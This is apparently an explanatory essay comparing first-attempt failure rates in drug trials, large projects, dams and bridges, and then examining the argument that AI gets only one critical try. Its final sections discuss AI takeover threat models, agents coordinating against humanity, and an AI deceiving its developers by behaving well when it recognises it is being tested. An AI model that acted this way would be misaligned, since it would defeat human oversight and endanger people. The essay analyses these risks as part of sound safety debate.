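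An AI system's safeguards fit this class better than the system as a whole does. They are meant to work even if training has gone wrong, so developers should judge them as if an opponent were present. They also have to stop people who want to steal or misuse the system, and those opponents exist whatever the AI's aims are. The record of broken ciphers gives almost no evidence about whether training will produce a hostile system in the first place.

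The survival of NIST's standards is a poor guide even to how well AI safeguards will hold up, unless those safeguards have had similar scrutiny. Outsiders had more than six years to attack the designs before NIST finished its first standards. An AI developer who changes the model and its safeguards every few months cannot give outsiders that long to attack any one version.

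## New drugs: failing to work compared with doing harm

Drug developers also spend years looking for faults before they release a product. Most of the drugs they test in people never reach the market, but early trials rarely cause lasting harm. A field can therefore have very low rates of both success and catastrophe.

Developers first test a drug on cells and animals. Human trials then usually run in three phases. In Phase I, researchers look for a safe range of doses in a small group, often healthy volunteers. In Phase II, they give the drug to patients to see whether it seems to work, and in Phase III, they test it on many more patients. A regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), then reviews the evidence and decides whether to approve the drug.

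### How few drugs reach approval

Chancellor (2024), in *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, analysed 10,954 development programmes from 2014 to 2023 for the data company Citeline. Each programme tested one drug against one disease.

| Stage | Share of programmes that passed |
|---|---|
| Phase I | 47.3% |
| Phase II | 28.0% |
| Phase III | 55.0% |
| Regulator's review | 91.8% |
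| All four | 6.7% |

The last figure is the product of the other four. Earlier studies of the same database put it at 10.4% in 2014, 9.6% in 2016 and 7.9% for 2011 to 2020. Chancellor suggests companies tackled the easier diseases first, and each new drug must compete with more existing ones. A growing share of programmes also target cancer, where only 4.7% succeed.

Companies also abandon drugs sooner than they used to. More than 75% of programmes passed Phase I in 2006–08, but fewer than 40% did in 2021–23, partly because researchers now often look for early signs that a drug works. Earlier decisions cannot be the whole explanation, because success rates in Phases II and III fell too. If companies were only discarding the same weak drugs sooner, a larger share of the remaining drugs should have passed those phases.

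A programme can fail even if the drug works. Chancellor lists poor sales prospects as a leading reason for stopping programmes, so the 6.7% figure understates how often a new drug does what its developers designed it to do.

Large companies appear to do about twice as well. *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) counted 2,092 drugs that 18 such companies tested between 2006 and 2022, and 274 FDA approvals, a success rate of 13.1%. The study's headline figure of 14.3% is the average of the companies' individual rates, which ranged from 8.1% at AbbVie to 22.8% at Amgen.

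Much of the gap between 6.7% and 14.3% probably comes from what each study counts. Suppose a company tests one drug against four cancers and wins approval for one of them. Chancellor would count one success in four programmes, while Schuhmacher and colleagues would count one success for one drug. Chancellor also multiplies the rates for separate phases, and Schuhmacher and colleagues warn that this mishandles trials that merge two phases or skip one.

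The companies also differ, since Citeline's database includes many small firms, while the 18 large companies have long experience. Large companies also buy many of their drugs from smaller firms. A drug that has already passed its early trials when they buy it has a better chance than one that has never been tested in people. As with rockets, the right rate depends on the question. An investor in one drug for one disease should start near 6.7%, while a large company asking whether a drug will ever win approval for anything can start nearer 14%.

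Drugs developed with the help of AI may do better than others in Phase I. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that 75% of such programmes at small companies passed Phase I over the latest three years, a far higher share than for similar programmes without AI. They did about as well as the others in Phase II, and too few have finished Phase III to judge.

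The Phase II result matters because a company can raise its Phase I success rate by letting weak drugs through, and those drugs should then fail in Phase II. Roland takes the normal Phase II rate as evidence that this isn't happening. But the sample is small, and success rates across the industry did not change from the previous year. If AI raised Phase I success to 75% everywhere and changed nothing else, Citeline's 6.7% would rise to about 10.6%, close to its 2014 level.

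### How often early trials injure volunteers

Penn Today describes a meta-analysis, led by Ezekiel Emanuel of the University of Pennsylvania, of 394 Phase I trials that Pfizer ran between 2004 and 2011. The trials had 11,028 healthy participants, counting people once for each trial they joined. Of these, 64% had at least one minor complaint, such as a headache, but only 34 (0.31%) had a serious adverse event, which includes anything that puts a person in hospital. Emanuel's team linked 11 of the 34 cases to the drug, or about one for every 1,000 participants. The drugs caused no deaths or lasting disabilities.

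The risk in first human trials could be higher, because Pfizer is an experienced company and people have often taken a drug before a given Phase I trial. But a small comparison in *A Meta-Analysis of Adverse Events in the Phase I Clinical Trials*, which covers 65 trials at a British research unit between 2016 and 2021, found fewer ill effects in first human trials than in the others, probably because first trials start with very low doses. Fifteen serious events occurred among the 3,194 participants.

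Another review, *Risks of phase I research with healthy participants*, covers 475 published trials with 27,185 participants and reports a median of zero serious events. That median means only that at least half the trials had none. Published trials may also understate the risk, because a company may be slower to publish a trial that went badly.

Disasters are so rare that even 27,000 participants are too few to measure their frequency. The European Medicines Agency's *Improving safety of first-in-human clinical trials* (2016) gives a larger count. Between 2005 and 2016, companies in the European Union ran about 14,700 Phase I trials with 305,000 participants. About 3,100 of the trials were first-in-human, and the agency knew of two severe incidents, or one for every 1,550 first-in-human trials. One volunteer died. At *EUFEMED London Conference 2017*, Jan de Hoon put the worldwide risk of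 death from the drug being tested at about 1 in 500,000 participants, based on five possible cases in 50 years.

By these figures, a new drug is more than a thousand times as likely to fail to win approval as to cause a disaster in its first human trial. The comparison is rough because the failure rate covers the whole development programme, while the disaster rate covers only the first human trial and leaves out the risks to patients in later ones. But the gap is far too large for these differences to account for it.

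### The TGN1412 trial

On 13 March 2006, six healthy men in London became the first people to receive TGN1412, an antibody that the company TeGenero had developed to treat diseases of the immune system. Two other volunteers received a placebo. The antibody activates T cells, which help control the body's defences.

Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues (2006) report in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* that staff started the infusions ten minutes apart. Severe headaches began 50 to 90 minutes after each man's infusion, and within 16 hours all six were critically ill. Their immune cells had released large amounts of inflammatory signals, which damaged their lungs and kidneys. All six survived, but CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials* reported that at least one might lose all his toes and some of his fingers.

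The staff started eight infusions at ten-minute intervals, which took little more than an hour. *TGN1412* (Attarwala, 2010) reports that the first man was already unwell when the last man received the drug. If the staff had treated one man and waited two hours, they would probably have harmed one person instead of six.

The human dose of TGN1412 was 500 times smaller than one monkeys had tolerated for four weeks. Dividing an animal dose by a large number protects people only if the drug affects both species in roughly the same way. TGN1412 did little to monkeys even at high doses, so the monkey results were no useful guide to a safe human dose. As with Castle Bravo and the broken encryption design SIKE, the error was much larger than the safety margin.

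There had been some warning. The monkeys' inflammatory signals had risen slightly, and TeGenero's own briefing document mentioned that the drug could cause a dangerous release of these signals. Attarwala also lists too little testing on human cells among the trial's mistakes. British regulators found no fault in how the drug was made and blamed an unexpected biological effect.

A British expert group recommended that researchers give the first dose of such drugs to one person and wait before treating anyone else. The European Medicines Agency then wrote its first guideline on initial human trials, aimed at high-risk drugs. For these drugs, researchers can base the starting dose on the smallest amount likely to have any effect in people, instead of the largest amount that did not harm animals.

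### The BIA 10-2474 trial

Ten years later, a trial in Rennes, France, followed most of this advice and still killed a volunteer. The Portuguese company Bial was testing BIA 10-2474, which blocks an enzyme involved in pain and mood. The *Report by the Temporary Specialist Scientific Committee* (2016), written by experts appointed by the French medicines agency (ANSM), describes the trial in detail.

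Bial had tested the drug on mice, rats, dogs and monkeys. Other companies had developed about ten similar drugs, and none had caused brain damage in people. The first human dose was about 1/400 of the amount that animal tests suggested was harmless. In each single-dose group, one volunteer received the drug and another a placebo before the other six took part. Single doses of up to 100 milligrams did no serious harm, and neither did daily doses of up to 20 milligrams for ten days.

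In January 2016 six volunteers began taking 50 milligrams a day. On the fifth evening one went into hospital. The staff did not think the drug was responsible, and at eight the next morning they gave the other five their sixth dose without waiting for the results of a brain scan. The first volunteer died. Four of the others developed neurological symptoms, and two still had problems with memory or coordination when they left hospital.

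The drug probably built up in the brain, which is the experts' view reported by Medical Xpress (2016). This would explain why five daily doses did more damage than a single dose twice as large. In some volunteers, the level in the blood was still rising at the fifth and sixth doses. The previous group had taken 200 milligrams in total without serious harm, while the injured volunteers had taken 250 or 300.

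The experts thought the trial's organisers should have learned more from their own volunteers. Animal tests had suggested that people would need 10 to 40 milligrams to block the enzyme completely. In the trial, 5 milligrams was almost enough, but the organisers kept their plan to go up to 100 milligrams a day. The last step also multiplied the daily dose by 2.5, after each earlier step had doubled it, although smaller steps would have been more cautious at higher doses. The trial's rules required it to stop only if four of the eight volunteers in a group became severely ill.

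The animal studies are harder to judge. A few rodents given very high doses had brain damage, and several monkeys became so ill that researchers put them down. ANSM's experts concluded that nothing in those studies should have prevented the trial, and warned that after any such accident, people can probably find something in the animal data that seems to predict it. That warning is fair, but it doesn't excuse giving the sixth dose when a volunteer was already in hospital.

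The European Medicines Agency revised its guideline in 2017. *The New First-in-Human EMA Guideline* (Breithaupt-Grögler, Hardman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the new version covers how to stagger volunteers in trials with repeated doses and how high the doses may go. The revision took effect in February 2018, according to a speaker at *The Association for Human Pharmacology in the Pharmaceutical Industry London Meeting 2018*. We can't easily tell whether the rules have helped. At a rate of one disaster in 1,550 first trials, several thousand trials would have to pass without another before anyone could be confident the risk had fallen.

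### How staged exposure limits harm

Testing a drug in stages limits the harm it can do if it proves dangerous. Animal tests catch many toxic drugs before any person takes them. With a low starting dose, a harmful drug is more likely to cause a mild symptom such as a headache before it causes organ failure. If researchers treat one volunteer first, a drug that would have injured everyone in the trial injures only that person.

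The number of people in a trial stage limits what researchers can learn from it. If a drug harms a fraction *p* of the people who take it, the chance that it harms at least one of *n* volunteers is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| How many people the drug harms | Chance of seeing it in 1 volunteer | In 6 volunteers | In 3,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 5 | 20% | 74% | Nearly 100% |
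| 1 in 100 | 1% | 6% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.06% | 26% |

The table shows why a single volunteer would have been enough to reveal the harm from TGN1412. It also shows that one volunteer staying healthy is only weak evidence that a drug doesn't harm one person in five. Researchers accept this limitation because the harms missed in a small stage are the less frequent ones, and the next stage is large enough to catch many of them.

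These calculations assume that harm appears while researchers are still watching, and that they recognise it. Both assumptions failed in trials of fialuridine, a drug for hepatitis B. Animals had tolerated doses a hundred times higher than people received, and 43 patients had taken it for two or four weeks without obvious liver damage. In the thirteenth week of a longer trial, one patient's liver suddenly began to fail.

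The researchers stopped the trial at once, but according to Attarwala, seven more patients developed severe liver damage after they stopped taking the drug. Five died, and two survived only because they received liver transplants. Fialuridine had entered the patients' DNA and probably disrupted the parts of their cells that produce energy. Adding patients to the short trial would not have revealed the danger, because the damage took months to appear. When researchers later gave the drug to infected woodchucks, the animals seemed well after eight weeks and began to sicken at about twelve.

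### Harm found after approval

Doctors start to use a drug under ordinary conditions once it is approved, so approval is closer to a first attempt, as defined earlier, than the first human dose is. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration Between 2001 and 2010* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) measured how often the trials before approval missed something important.

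A study followed 222 new drugs for a median of nearly 12 years. For 71 of them (32%), a safety problem led to a withdrawal, a new label warning of the most prominent kind, or a public safety notice from the FDA. For half of these 71, the first such event came more than four years after approval. Only three of the 222 (1.4%) were withdrawn for safety reasons.

The 32% is therefore a poor estimate of how often an approved drug turns out to be a mistake, because doctors went on prescribing most of these drugs, with more care or to fewer patients. But it is good evidence that years of staged testing leave many serious faults undiscovered. Problems were more common among drugs the FDA had approved through a faster route on preliminary evidence. This may be because those drugs had less testing, though they also tend to treat more serious diseases.

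The table above partly explains the record. A harm that affects one patient in 10,000 would probably not appear among 3,000 people in trials, but if a million people took the drug, it would injure about 100 of them. Some more frequent harms also go unnoticed because they look like ordinary illness. The painkiller Vioxx, for example, raised the risk of heart attacks, which are common anyway, and millions of people took it before its maker withdrew it in 2004.

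In each of these cases, doctors could stop prescribing the drug, and people who had never taken it were safe. Staged exposure depends on both conditions as much as on early warning signs, and the same would be true for AI developers who release a model to a few users first. Some drugs also harm people who never took them. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, thousands of babies were born with malformed limbs because their mothers had taken thalidomide, a sedative that seemed safe for the women.

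Oral polio vaccine is a more extreme case because it contains a weakened live virus that can pass from a vaccinated child to other people. Where few people are immune, the virus has occasionally regained the ability to paralyse. Researchers who watched only the vaccinated children would miss that danger, and ending vaccination would not stop a virus already spreading.

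## Large structures and plants: overruns, poor performance and collapse

The builders of a dam, a bridge or a chemical plant usually have to finish the whole thing before they can see whether it works, whereas drug researchers can give a first dose to one volunteer and stop if it goes badly.

People may call a large structure or plant a failure because it cost too much, produces less than its designers promised, or fell down. These outcomes have different causes, and one can be nearly a hundred times as common as another.

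### Missed budgets and deadlines

The Sydney Opera House is one of the most admired buildings in the world, but it far overran its schedule and budget. According to *How Common Is Cost Overrun and Cost Growth?*, a committee chose the design in 1957, and the builders expected to finish in 1963. The building opened in 1973 and cost about 14 times the original estimate.

Bent Flyvbjerg has collected data on about 16,000 large projects. *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), which he wrote with the journalist Dan Gardner, reports how many met their goals.

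| Goals met | Share of projects |
|---|---|
| Budget | 47.9% |
| Budget and schedule | 8.5% |
| Budget, schedule and promised benefits | 0.5% |

If forecasters were as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic, about half of all projects would meet each goal, and one in eight would meet all three even if the goals were independent. Only one in 200 does, so the forecasts are heavily biased towards optimism. This bias is not visible in the budget figure alone, because 47.9% is close to half.

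Software and other IT projects cost 73% more than planned on average, but a minority of projects with very large overruns accounts for that average. In Flyvbjerg's data, 18% ran at least 50% over budget, and those averaged 447% over. The other 82% must therefore have come in slightly under budget on average. A manager who has run five such projects has more than a one in three chance of never having seen a large overrun, and may budget for the next project as if large overruns did not happen.

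An overrun is the gap between a forecast and a result, so it measures forecasting at least as much as engineering. A government could get rid of most overruns by doubling every budget, without changing what it builds.

Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui argued in 2018 that Flyvbjerg's work on transport projects exaggerated cost overruns, partly because it measured them from early budgets, set before many decisions about what to build. Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied that early budgets are the right baseline because politicians approve projects based on them. Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute by recalculating the overruns, because the full database is not public.

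A project's measured cost overrun depends heavily on when the estimate was made, so an overrun rate is hard to interpret without that date. *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981) compared successive cost estimates for 40 industrial plants, after adjusting for inflation and for changes in what each plant was meant to produce. The earliest estimates averaged 49% of the final cost and the latest averaged 93%. A plant with these average estimates would finish about 104% over its first estimate and 8% over its last.

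Engineering affects these overruns indirectly, because estimators cannot price equipment that nobody yet knows the plant will need. Merrow and colleagues found that most of the error in the estimates depended on how much of the technology was new, how well the company had defined the project and its site, and how complex the plant was. Inflation, new regulations and bad weather, which companies often blame, were minor causes.

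### New plants that produced too little

Merrow and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, also studied how well the plants worked. The US Department of Energy wanted to know what to expect from plants that would make fuel from coal or shale. Too few of those existed to study, so RAND collected data from 34 companies on 44 chemical, oil and minerals plants in the United States and Canada. Most used some new technology, and a few standard plants were included for comparison.

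The study measured each plant's output in months 7 to 12 after start-up, as a share of the output its designers intended. Planners usually assumed 85 to 95%. The 43 plants with output data averaged 72%, and 22 of them were below 85%. Ten produced half the intended output or less. Owners permanently lowered their expectations for many of those ten, and most reported losing money on them.

| Type of plant | Plants | Average output |
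|---|---|---|
| No unproven steps | 9 | 94% |
| One or more unproven steps | 34 | 66% |
| Processes mainly liquids or gases | 28 | 84% |
| Processes mainly solids | 15 | 49% |

A step here is a stage that changes the material physically or chemically, and it is unproven if nobody has used its technology commercially. Only two of the 15 solids plants reached 85%. Merrow and colleagues suspected that engineers understood the behaviour of solids less well than that of liquids and gases.

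They then looked for the combination of features that best predicted output, and arrived at this formula:

Output (% of design) = 85.8 − 9.7*N* + 0.33*B* − 4.1*W* − 17.9*S*

*N* is the number of unproven steps. *B* is the percentage of the plant's heat and material flow equations that engineers could base on data from earlier plants instead of theory. *W* is the engineers' rating, from 0 to 5, of how much trouble waste handling caused during development. *S* is 1 for a solids plant and 0 for any other.

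For a plant that processes liquids, with one unproven step, 80% of its equations known from experience and a waste rating of 1, the formula predicts 98% of the intended output. For a plant that processes solids, with three unproven steps, 20% of its equations known from experience and a waste rating of 3, it predicts 33%.

The formula accounts for about 90% of the variation among the 43 plants, but it would probably do worse on new ones. Merrow and colleagues chose the four features after seeing the results, from a database with about 400 items on each plant, and they checked the formula against the same plants. The waste ratings may also reflect hindsight, since engineers at a plant that works badly have more reason to remember problems. Merrow and colleagues warn against relying on the exact numbers.

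Even a rough version of the formula is useful because it counts how much of a plant is new, so planners don't have to decide whether the whole plant is new, a question that was hard to answer for rockets. They can count the unproven steps as soon as they have a basic diagram of the process, long before construction, and estimate roughly what they would gain by replacing one with a proven step. RAND later published instructions for making such predictions in Horvath (1983), *Pioneer Plants Study User's Manual*.

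Neither the total number of steps in the plant nor the number of proven steps that nobody had previously joined together improved the predictions. This is surprising, because many faults in small satellites and computer chips appeared only when working parts had to work together.

The sample may be too small to reveal a modest effect. The plants also had half a year to recover before the study's assessment period began, which may also explain the result. They averaged only about 40% of their intended output in the first three months. Operators could use that time to adjust the connections between steps and replace parts that didn't fit, which a spacecraft's builders can't do after launch.

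### Dams that fail when they first fill

A dam that breaks can drown a town, which is far worse than the financial loss when a chemical plant produces too little. The International Commission on Large Dams, a professional body, found that 311 of 35,230 large dams (0.88%) had failed, meaning that they collapsed or released their water out of control (ICOLD, 2019). The count excludes many dams in Asia, where the recorded failure rate was so low that the records were probably incomplete.

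Dams that fail usually do so early in their lives. In Foster, Fell and Spannagle's study of earth and rock dams, *The statistics of embankment dam failures and accidents* (2000), about half of the failures in operation came from internal erosion, in which seeping water carries away soil until it opens a path through the dam or the ground beneath. According to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Internal Erosion Risks for Embankments and Foundations* (2019), which summarises their data, about two-thirds of failures happened while the reservoir was first filling or within the first five years of operation.

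The timing of the failures depended on where the water got through. Of 50 failures from erosion through the dam itself, 24 (48%) happened during the first filling and seven more in the rest of the first five years. Of 20 failures from erosion through the ground below, four happened during the first filling and ten more in the rest of the first five years.

A dam's first filling is its first attempt in the sense used for rockets and spacecraft, because the complete dam has not had to hold back water before. Engineers can test soil samples in a laboratory, but a small sample may not contain the crack or loose layer that lets water through.

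*Estimated Rates of Failure for Dams in the United States* (Dupuis, De Melo and Rix, 2023) puts the failure rate at 0.18% a year in a dam's first five years, about seven times the 0.026% a year between the ages of 20 and 50. The paper calls these figures rough, because many old failures went unrecorded and because it counts any uncontrolled release of water as a failure, whatever the damage.

In many of these counts, most dam failures happen in the dam's early years, but very few dams fail that early. Of the 11,105 large dams in ICOLD's data that date from 1976 to 2000, 32 have failed, 59% of them within five years, so the risk in the first five years was about 1 in 600. Of the 2,641 built after 2000, ten have failed, all within five years, which is about 1 in 260. ICOLD suggests that the internet may have made recent failures easier to find, and ten cases are too few to establish that dams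 are getting worse.

Embankment dams have clearly improved over a longer period. FERC's *Internal Erosion* (2010), a training presentation from the US agency that regulates hydropower dams, reports that their annual failure rate fell from 8.6 per 10,000 dams before 1950 to 2.7 after. Annual rates are a fairer comparison than counts of how many old and new dams have ever failed, because old dams have had more time to fail.

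The rate of collapse is low in large part because people noticed trouble in time. The Bureau of Reclamation, which runs many of the dams in the American West, has more than 230 embankment dams whose failure could do serious damage. Internal erosion caused known incidents at 60 of them, but only one failed. Teton Dam in Idaho burst during its first filling in 1976 and killed 11 people.

Many of the other incidents might have stayed small anyway, so we can't conclude that a quarter of the dams would have burst without help. But according to FERC's presentation, engineers stopped a large number of developing failures, for example by lowering the water or blocking the leak. A dam that nobody could inspect or drain would be more dangerous than the 0.88% suggests, but we can't tell from the records how much more.

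### Bridges that went beyond earlier experience

Engineers often make a structure longer, taller or lighter than the ones that already work. Past successes may then be little evidence that the new one will work, because a force too weak to matter in a small structure can destroy a larger one.

A 1977 study of 143 structural accidents by Sibly and Walker found a pattern in which a weakness in a well-established type of bridge eventually led to a collapse, according to Engineers Ireland's *The 30 year failure cycle*. The engineer Henry Petroski retells the main cases in American Scientist (2004). The first was an iron railway bridge over the River Dee, which collapsed in 1847. A government inspector had disliked the design but approved it, more or less because many similar bridges seemed to be standing up well.

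The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State shows how such a weakness can develop over decades. Wind had destroyed several suspension bridges in the early 19th century. John Roebling, who designed some of the most successful later bridges, studied those failures and added diagonal cables to stop the roadway from moving. 20th-century designers thought these cables unnecessary and left them out. Through the 1930s they also made roadways thinner and narrower, especially in remote places where two lanes of traffic were enough.

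By the end of that decade several of these bridges were moving in unexpected ways. Engineers added cables, but disagreed about where to put them because they didn't fully understand the motion. Tacoma Narrows had the third-longest suspended span in the world, about 850 metres, and its roadway was only 12 metres wide. Its designers did not consider how wind could make the roadway oscillate, because no suspension bridge designers did at the time.

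The roadway of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge began to bounce while workers were still building it, and it kept bouncing at intervals after the bridge opened in July 1940. The official inquiry found no evidence that this up-and-down motion had damaged the structure, according to STRUCTURE magazine's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940*. On the morning of 7 November, in a wind of about 65 kilometres an hour, the roadway also began to twist, and the bridge collapsed before noon. The inquiry concluded that at higher wind speeds such twisting tends to grow once it starts.

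The bridge bounced harmlessly for four months, but this could not show that it was safe, because a different motion destroyed it. A stronger roadway might have survived, but a safety margin chosen for heavy traffic or steady wind would have helped only by luck. The bridge's movements were a warning, but people did not recognise how serious it was, as also happened before the TGN1412 trial.

Sibly and Walker also noticed that the major collapses came about 30 years apart, in 1847, 1879, 1907, 1940 and 1970. Petroski suggests that each generation of engineers forgets what the previous one learned. In the early 1990s he speculated that another major failure would come around 2000, probably of a cable-stayed bridge, a type whose roadway hangs directly from its towers.

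No completed cable-stayed bridge had suffered such a collapse by 2004. But London's Millennium Bridge, a footbridge, swayed so much under its first crowds in June 2000 that it closed after three days. Petroski counted this as fulfilling the prediction. That is generous, since the bridge was a different type, did not fall, and reopened in 2002 after engineers fitted equipment to stop the swaying. If a closure for repairs counts as a failure, other years probably had failures too, and the 30-year pattern may disappear.

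The evidence that extending a design is dangerous has a similar weakness. The famous bridges in the study all collapsed, and it does not report how many record-setting bridges stood. The Tay Bridge in Scotland is also a poor example of extending a design. It was the longest bridge in the world when it opened in 1878, but none of its spans was longer than those engineers had built before. It fell in a storm the next year, probably because it was poorly designed and built.

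Dams provide a better test, because ICOLD counted the ones that stood as well as the ones that failed. About 1% of dams between 15 and 75 metres high have failed, compared with four of the 1,627 taller ones (0.25%). ICOLD thinks the tallest dams probably had better designers, builders and operators. Merrow and colleagues found no link between a plant's size and how well it worked. Size alone therefore seems a poor predictor of failure. The Tacoma Narrows bridge was dangerous because its designers made it long, narrow and light without studying how wind would affect it.

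### Three failure rates for large dams

Even within one industry, the failure rate depends on what counts as failure. Ansar, Flyvbjerg and colleagues reported in 2014 that about three-quarters of the 245 large dams they studied cost more than planned. The World Commission on Dams, an international panel, found in 2000 that roughly half of the hydropower dams it surveyed generated less electricity than their planners promised.

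| Outcome | Approximate share of large dams |
|---|---|
| Cost more than planned | 75% |
| Generated less electricity than planned (hydropower dams only) | 50% |
| Collapsed or released water out of control | 0.9% |

The three studies used different samples, but that can't explain such a large gap between the first rate and the last. People who live downstream need the last rate, or preferably the rate for a dam's first few years.

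A high rate of overruns does not imply a high rate of collapse. Builders who find cracked rock under a dam and stop to seal it will probably miss their budget and deadline, but the dam will be safer. Delays helped the James Webb telescope in the same way. By contrast, students under pressure to launch on time cut the final tests of their satellites.

Even the rate of collapse is an imperfect measure of harm. Some of the 311 failures killed nobody. ICOLD's list also includes Vajont in Italy, where a landslide fell into the reservoir in 1963 and sent a wave over the dam. The dam is still standing, but the wave killed about 2,000 people in the valley below.

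## The argument that AI gets only one critical attempt

After Teton Dam burst, engineers could study the site and build other dams more safely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks people would get no such chance after a serious mistake with *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than humans.

Yudkowsky made the argument in a 2022 essay, and MIRI's *AGI Ruin* is a later edition of it. The argument also appears in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, and in *Irretrievability*, the 2026 essay on Viking 1, Mars Observer and the Maginot Line. The argument has four premises.

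1. At some point, AI systems will be able to kill or permanently disempower humanity if they try.
2. If they succeed, people get no second attempt.
3. That situation will differ from all earlier tests in ways that matter.
4. New complex systems seldom work the first time under such conditions.

The conclusion is that humanity's first attempt will probably fail.

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky predicts that people would solve the problem within a hundred years if they could retry without limit. The essay gives the example of neural networks, most of which used a complicated function called a sigmoid for decades, although a far simpler function that replaces negative numbers with zero works much better. Yudkowsky expects the solutions for superintelligence to be simple too, but fears that people will have to act before they find them.

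According to *Book Review*, the book's claim is that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence under roughly present conditions with roughly current techniques. The reviewer agrees but would add "probably".

### Whether AI could overpower humanity

MIRI's case for the first premise starts with the claim that AI will keep improving after it matches people. *The Problem* predicts that human-level AI would soon lead to superintelligence. Yudkowsky points to AlphaZero, a program that surpassed all human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself. *AGI Ruin* describes how a superintelligence might turn knowledge into power. It could order proteins from a laboratory by email and persuade someone to mix them, producing microscopic machines that could build deadlier ones.

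Go is weak evidence for this, because a computer can easily play millions of practice games, each with a clear winner. Nobody can practise microscopic engineering that way, as Yudkowsky acknowledges. An AI would have to work out much of it from theory and a few experiments, as physicists did before the first nuclear test.

In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, Joe Carlsmith distinguishes four ways AI agents could gain a “decisive strategic advantage”, roughly the ability to take over if they tried. An agent here is an AI system that pursues goals by acting in the world.

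| Type of advantage | How humanity would lose control | Carlsmith's view of the chances of avoiding it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One agent takes over without help from other agents | Possible, if the rest of the world stays strong enough |
| Coordination | Several agents take over together | Harder, because people may need some agents to restrain others |
| Short-term correlation | Many agents seek power at about the same time, without a shared plan | Harder still, because preventing agents from cooperating is not enough |
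| Long-term correlation | Many agents seek power over a longer period, without a shared plan | Easier than the short-term type, because people have time to correct each case |

The first two types are closely connected. A company might need a superintelligent AI to defend its computers from a superintelligent hacker, and a country might need AI weapons to resist another country's. No single agent could then take over, but all of them together might. Carlsmith suggests relying more on tools that have no goals of their own and preventing agents from communicating privately, but he doubts that people could stop highly superintelligent agents from cooperating.

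Agents could also act at the same time without agreeing to. A war might give many of them an opportunity at once, or one agent's rebellion might encourage others to join. Timing matters a lot in these cases because people may be able to contain one agent if the next escapes human control six months later, but may not have time if it escapes a few days later.

The first premise is therefore partly a prediction about what people will choose to do, and Carlsmith thinks they should try to make the premise false for any single AI. He compares AI agents with human groups. Nobody today could take over the world alone, but some large groups perhaps could if all their members tried. This comparison raises the question of how much our safety from those groups depends on their good intentions, and how much on other obstacles that might not stop AI.

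Yudkowsky expects superintelligent agents to bargain and reach an agreement that gives them no reason to spare people. He also points out that using AIs to restrain other AIs is a plan that must work the first time. He compares such plans to an aircraft's wings, which do not remove its weight. The comparison is fair, but wings let an aircraft fly despite its weight, and a plan that has to work the first time may still be a good one.

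### Whether failure would rule out another attempt

If failure means that AI permanently disempowers humanity, the second premise is true by definition. Carlsmith argues that the premise therefore shows nothing about how likely failure is. Any action that rests on an assumption is a critical attempt if the actor could not recover from the assumption being false. Sipping from a new bottle of water is an example, because the drinker assumes that the water is not lethal.

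A commenter on *Irretrievability* makes the related objection that calling AI a "one-shot" extinction risk might add nothing, because extinction is always irreversible. Another commenter replies by distinguishing critical attempts from time limits. If a mission to deflect an asteroid fails, people can launch a second one if they have time, but a failed superintelligence might itself stop people from building another. *AGI Ruin* describes a time limit as well. Yudkowsky expects that within two years of the first developer being able to destroy the world, about five more will be able to. He thinks the time limit or the single critical attempt would be a severe threat even on its own.

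Many mistakes with AI would be survivable, but this does not refute the second premise. France could lose a soldier or a skirmish in 1940 without losing the war, but it had only one chance to win the war. A new shoe company can try many designs but usually goes bankrupt only once. Yudkowsky calls it a fallacy to conclude that a project allows second chances because many of its parts do. His logic is correct, but it does not establish how much people would learn from the survivable mistakes.

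The means of correcting a system can also fail, as when a software update cut off contact with the Viking 1 lander. Developers who intend to retrain or switch off a misbehaving AI likewise depend on their controls working.

There may also be several critical attempts. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects each generation of AI to help build the next, with a new chance of disaster each time. In a comment on *Irretrievability*, he guesses that a single critical attempt would fail about a third of the time if the usual over-optimism were the only problem. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one failure in *n* attempts would be 1 − (2/3)ⁿ, which is 56% for two attempts and 70% for three.

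Independence is a strong assumption. Surviving the first attempt would be some evidence that the developers' methods work, so the risk at the second should be lower unless the problem has become harder. Kokotajlo expects it to become harder in some ways, because people will understand less and less of what the AIs are doing. He puts the chance of failure at 80 or 90% if companies keep racing one another, but his overall estimate is lower because governments might agree on rules.

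### How much people can learn beforehand

The main dispute is about *transfer*, the extent to which lessons from safe trials hold in the dangerous attempt. Developers can learn *alignment*, or how to get an AI to have the aims they intend, only from systems that do not kill everyone when something goes wrong. Those systems are weaker than the dangerous ones, and they may behave well because misbehaving would not succeed. Yudkowsky compares this to lending someone ten dollars to see whether they can be trusted with a billion.

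*AGI Ruin* predicts that many problems will not appear until AI is already dangerous. One is that an AI might deliberately look well behaved to deceive its developers. Lacking better information, Yudkowsky guesses that about half of the problems would appear only after AI had begun to deceive people in this way. Researchers could try to produce these later problems early, in a laboratory, but they would have to foresee all the dangerous ones, create realistic versions, and find solutions that still worked in the real case.

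Kokotajlo adds that a new AI usually differs from the last one in many ways at once, and that it may recognise when it is being tested. He asks readers to imagine spacecraft software with a setting that is always 1 in tests and 0 when astronauts are aboard, and engineers who cannot read the code to see what the setting affects. Even an AI that was honest in every test might change its aims after working with thousands of copies of itself and encountering arguments that no test had included.

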